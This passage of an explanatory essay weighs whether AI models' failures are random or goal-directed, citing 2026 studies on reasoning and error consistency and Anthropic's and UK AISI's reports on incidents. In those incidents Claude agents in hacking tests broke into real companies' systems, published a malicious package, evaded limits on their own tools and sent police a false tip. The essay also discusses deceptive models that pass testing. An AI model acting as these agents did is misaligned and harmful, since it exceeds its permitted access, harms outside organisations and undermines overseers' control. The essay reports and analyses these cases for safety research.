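One commenter found the effect of length obvious, because models and people both make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect deliberate misbehaviour to increase as well. Yet hard tasks can also produce consistent mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examines 8,000 runs by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 61 cases on the hardest tasks, a model took much the same actions on every run, and in 52 of those cases it got the answer wrong.

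Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model's output traces a path through an enormous space of possible states, and almost none of the systems that could trace such paths optimise a fixed goal. The critic replies by quoting Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. The author accepts this but says that every such property takes effort to train. They still disagree about what training pushes models towards. The critic notes that AI companies put great effort into building systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. The author thinks this effort reduces errors overall but doesn't particularly push the remaining ones towards either bias or variance.

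The most serious objection is that the tests cannot detect deliberate deception. The author replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. But that bias would appear only once the model acted on its goal. A model that behaved well during testing would show only its honest mistakes, which could be as scattered as any other model's. The safety questions don't help, since a deceptive model would give the approved answer.

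Another commenter defends the more modest claim that scattered failures are some evidence against the idea that AI systems tend to keep their skills in new situations but lose the right goal. Systems with that tendency should fail in consistent ways, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin. The commenter considers this extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. According to a further comment, skilled behaviour can itself vary. In some games the best strategy is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent to anyone who scored the moves instead of the results.

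### Tests on the same and newer models

A later experiment found an effect that seems to point the other way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3 whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Everything else about the model, including its weights, stays the same. The models answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this probability is

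C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If six of the eight answers are wrong, and five of those are 12 and one is 15, then C is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.67. The table gives the smaller model's average C and the share of problems on which fewer than half of its answers were right.

| Test | C, reasoning on | C, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
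| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.0% | 21.4% |

Reasoning made wrong answers rarer and more alike. In all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Because the reasoning model fails mainly on harder problems, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that had at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The result held in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

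This does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with no reasoning. The two measures also differ, because error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer five times out of eight and the same wrong answer the other three times, C is 1 because its wrong answers always coincide, but its error-incoherence is 0.63. Reasoning could therefore make a model's wrong answers more alike and also raise its error-incoherence by making it right more often.

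Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage is a mild distribution shift that leaves the correct answer unchanged. It lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and reasoning models lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. But models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer over five runs, while reasoning models' answers varied.

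This result is closer to Hägele and colleagues' than to Althoubi's, but the temperature setting may explain it. Akimitsu ran the models at temperature zero, where a model that answers directly has little room to vary, but small differences early in a long chain of thought can still grow. Althoubi used a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning both on and off. The 38 models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

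*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' outcomes are only modestly consistent between runs, and that the latest models are not reliably better. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether models' preferences change in a steady order as a feature of the choice varies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano passed this test 58.2% of the time with reasoning on, while the larger standard GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time with reasoning off. Reasoning may therefore make a model's preferences more orderly even where long reasoning makes its mistakes less orderly.

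### The missing model without RL

None of this shows what RL contributes, because switching off Qwen3's reasoning leaves the effects of its RL training in the weights. Hägele and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3, one with pretraining only, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason, but only on accuracy. They read the first two versions' answers directly from their output probabilities, without generating text, so those versions produced no reasoning that could vary.

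They also repeated the size experiment with Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which are not reasoning models. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size in Gemma 3, as it had in Qwen3, but not in Llama 3. The pattern can therefore appear without RL on long reasoning, but these families differ from Qwen3 in too many other ways to isolate the effect of RL.

*The Alignment Paradox* comes closer to a matched comparison because it tests five pairs of models before and after post-training. On factual questions, errors made with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to the questions that produced these errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. A detector that uses disagreement between answers to identify errors scored 0.78 on the original models but 0.51 on the post-trained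 ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

So post-training can make mistakes more consistent, but it combines SFT with other methods. Answers that a model gives with such confidence are bound to recur often. These confident errors made up only 11% of Mistral 7B's errors after post-training, up from 1% before. Repeating a false name also doesn't show that a model has a goal.

### Harder questions and changed goals

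Hägele and colleagues studied the shift from easy questions to hard ones and from short tasks to long ones. The goal is still the correct answer throughout. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to add more chasms and enemies but leave the coin at the right-hand end. An agent would die more often and in more varied places, and its error-incoherence might well rise, but nobody could tell from those deaths whether it was heading for the coin or just moving right.

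Hägele and colleagues themselves expect consistent errors in some conditions. They divide bias into two parts,

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part of the bias, bias_mesa, is how far a model's average behaviour departs from its training objective. The second, bias_spec, is how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. The researchers think bias_spec was negligible in their tasks. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that bias_spec will come to dominate as models become more capable, because better training shrinks both the variance and bias_mesa but brings the model closer to the wrong objective. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals.

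InstructGPT's advice on stealing is an error of this second kind if the feedback it was trained on was wrong. The CoinRun agent's error is of the first kind, because its reward was correct but it learned a different goal. GPQA and SWE-bench were unlikely to reveal such an error in the reasoning models, since neither test separates the intended goal from a proxy the models might have learned.

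## Failures observed outside controlled experiments

Benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench keep a model within a set task. In 2026, several AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and acted on real computer systems, sometimes for hours. Their developers had trained them with both imitation and RL, so these incidents don't show the effect of either method alone, but they give some idea of how agents fail in practice.

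### Hacking tests that reached the internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests made by an outside company, which required them to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

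| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the test | It lost access |
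| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine after disabling its own target | Part of the test | It used up its token budget |

The agents kept most of their skills. Mythos 5 planned to publish its package in a public software repository and wait for the target to install it. Opening an account there was difficult, and the model took more than 1,300 actions to get past a series of obstacles before it published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and all of them were probably security companies' scanners.

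In this run, Mythos 5 kept finding new ways to reach the outcome given in its prompt, which is good evidence that it was pursuing that outcome. Most tests of emergent misalignment don't provide good evidence that a model is pursuing any outcome. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

If the models had a wrong goal, it was therefore something like "retrieve the data by any means", when the intended goal was "retrieve the data without harming anyone outside the test". In a sealed test, both goals lead to the same behaviour because the models can't harm anyone outside it. The open connection made the two goals lead to different behaviour, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

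### A false belief about the surroundings

An agent with the intended goal and all its skills can still do harm if it is mistaken about where it is. This failure would be neither a breakdown nor pursuit of a wrong goal. KataGo made a similar mistake when it misjudged a ring of stones. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

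The evidence against a simple false belief is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run separately to copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but usually didn't while it was pursuing the task.

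Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added signs. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told bluntly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

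A tool that turns a network's internal activity into text gave weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the tool described the internal activity as a sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool can invent content.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a separate incident from July, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated versions of that test. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. UK AISI (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions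 in the original tests.

False belief explains more of the behaviour in the other runs. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed that moment with a sentence inserted at the start of the model's reasoning. The model stopped in every replay where the sentence said the situation was real, and in none where it said the internet was simulated.

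Opus 4.7 was mistaken about having permission. When Anthropic questioned it at different points in the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. Adding a record of the company's long history to the replays made almost no difference. Adding a notice prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's site from 69% to 23%, and in most of that 23% it only read data. A direct prohibition in the user's turn reduced the share to zero.

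But these beliefs also made it easier for the models to continue the task. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model withdrew its claim every time. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. When the research model saw only clear evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real systems alone but always searched for other targets that might be simulated. If a model tends to reach whatever belief lets it continue, the task is shaping the belief, and false belief cannot fully replace a wrong goal as the explanation.

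### Goals, habits and rewards

The research model seems to have been capable of stopping, by the behavioural test, because a better prompt often made it stop. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment failed. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays started later, after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

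Mythos 5 also responded to a reminder to stay within the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This recalls the copycat policies that kept repeating their last action, and Anthropic suspects that such momentum also biased how the model interpreted new evidence. A tendency to continue could explain why Mythos 5 did not reconsider its plan, but not how it kept finding new ways to pursue it.

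Whether the models' behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization also depends on whether their rewards were correct. Many of Anthropic's RL environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. Some environments were also faulty and lacked the intended solution. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by noting that its surroundings were simulated. This became less common during training, which is some evidence that the rewards did not consistently encourage it.

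Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few impossible tasks, where only accepting failure earned a reward. It released a version without this training, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. It later trained another copy on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. The extra tasks probably helped because, like the CoinRun levels with moved coins, they separated the intended goal from the proxy during training.

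### Whether the same thing would happen again

In the Opus 4.7 incident, all four runs mistook the same real company for the target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs under real conditions. In a simulation based on several of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The simulation rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

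If one scores each run only by whether the model crossed the line, error-incoherence equals the share of runs in which it did not. That gives 0.18 in the simulation and 0.79 in the AISI tests. A high figure does not mean that the failures were aimless, because a model that fails in only a minority of runs can still act purposefully when it fails. In the worst AISI run, according to an AISI paper that Willison quotes, the model created an account on a code-sharing site and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a planned attack, which failed.

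Good behaviour can also happen by chance. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run unchanged from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### Workarounds and erratic failures

Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around limits in their own web tool, and reached data that required a token or a fee. The real-world effects were minimal. Most of these cases look like smaller versions of the hacking incidents, because the models stayed skilful and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

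One case in the same report looks more like confusion. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description of the killer. The tip went to spam, and the police did not investigate it.

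The tip had no apparent purpose related to the murder. But the model had found the form and written a plausible message for it, and "complete a task on this page" fits both its behaviour and its instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The tip looked senseless to the police, but the model may have been competently doing its assigned task without taking its effects into account. Researchers would have to send the model back to the same page many times to learn whether the tip was a fluke.

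Hägele and colleagues cite two accounts from 2025, by Spiess and by Nolan, as evidence that models often fail in ways that seem random and serve no goal. They add that trying again often fixes such failures. Retrying is the right test for randomness, because a single failure can look random even if the model would repeat it every time.

In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model made an erratic mistake and then acted competently. It accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but another configuration error prevented it from ending the run. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it explored its surroundings, broke into an outside machine and collected more credentials there. If the first attempt to give up had worked, this would have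 been an ordinary failed test and probably would not have been reported.

### Which failures get noticed

Incident reports over-represent competent failures, because an agent that breaks into a company makes the news, while one that gets stuck looks like any other failed run. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, but it began by looking for signs of internet access, so the search would have missed agents that simply broke down. Competent failures can also go unnoticed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had detected the intrusions before Anthropic notified them.

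Anthropic warned in July, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. The closest test in its September report compares different kinds of RL training, not RL with imitation. Anthropic simulated part of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, from an earlier incident involving OpenAI. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments with exploitable rewards did so in 38% of runs. This links competent misbehaviour to badly designed rewards, but a model with no RL training might also have attacked, or got stuck on the way.
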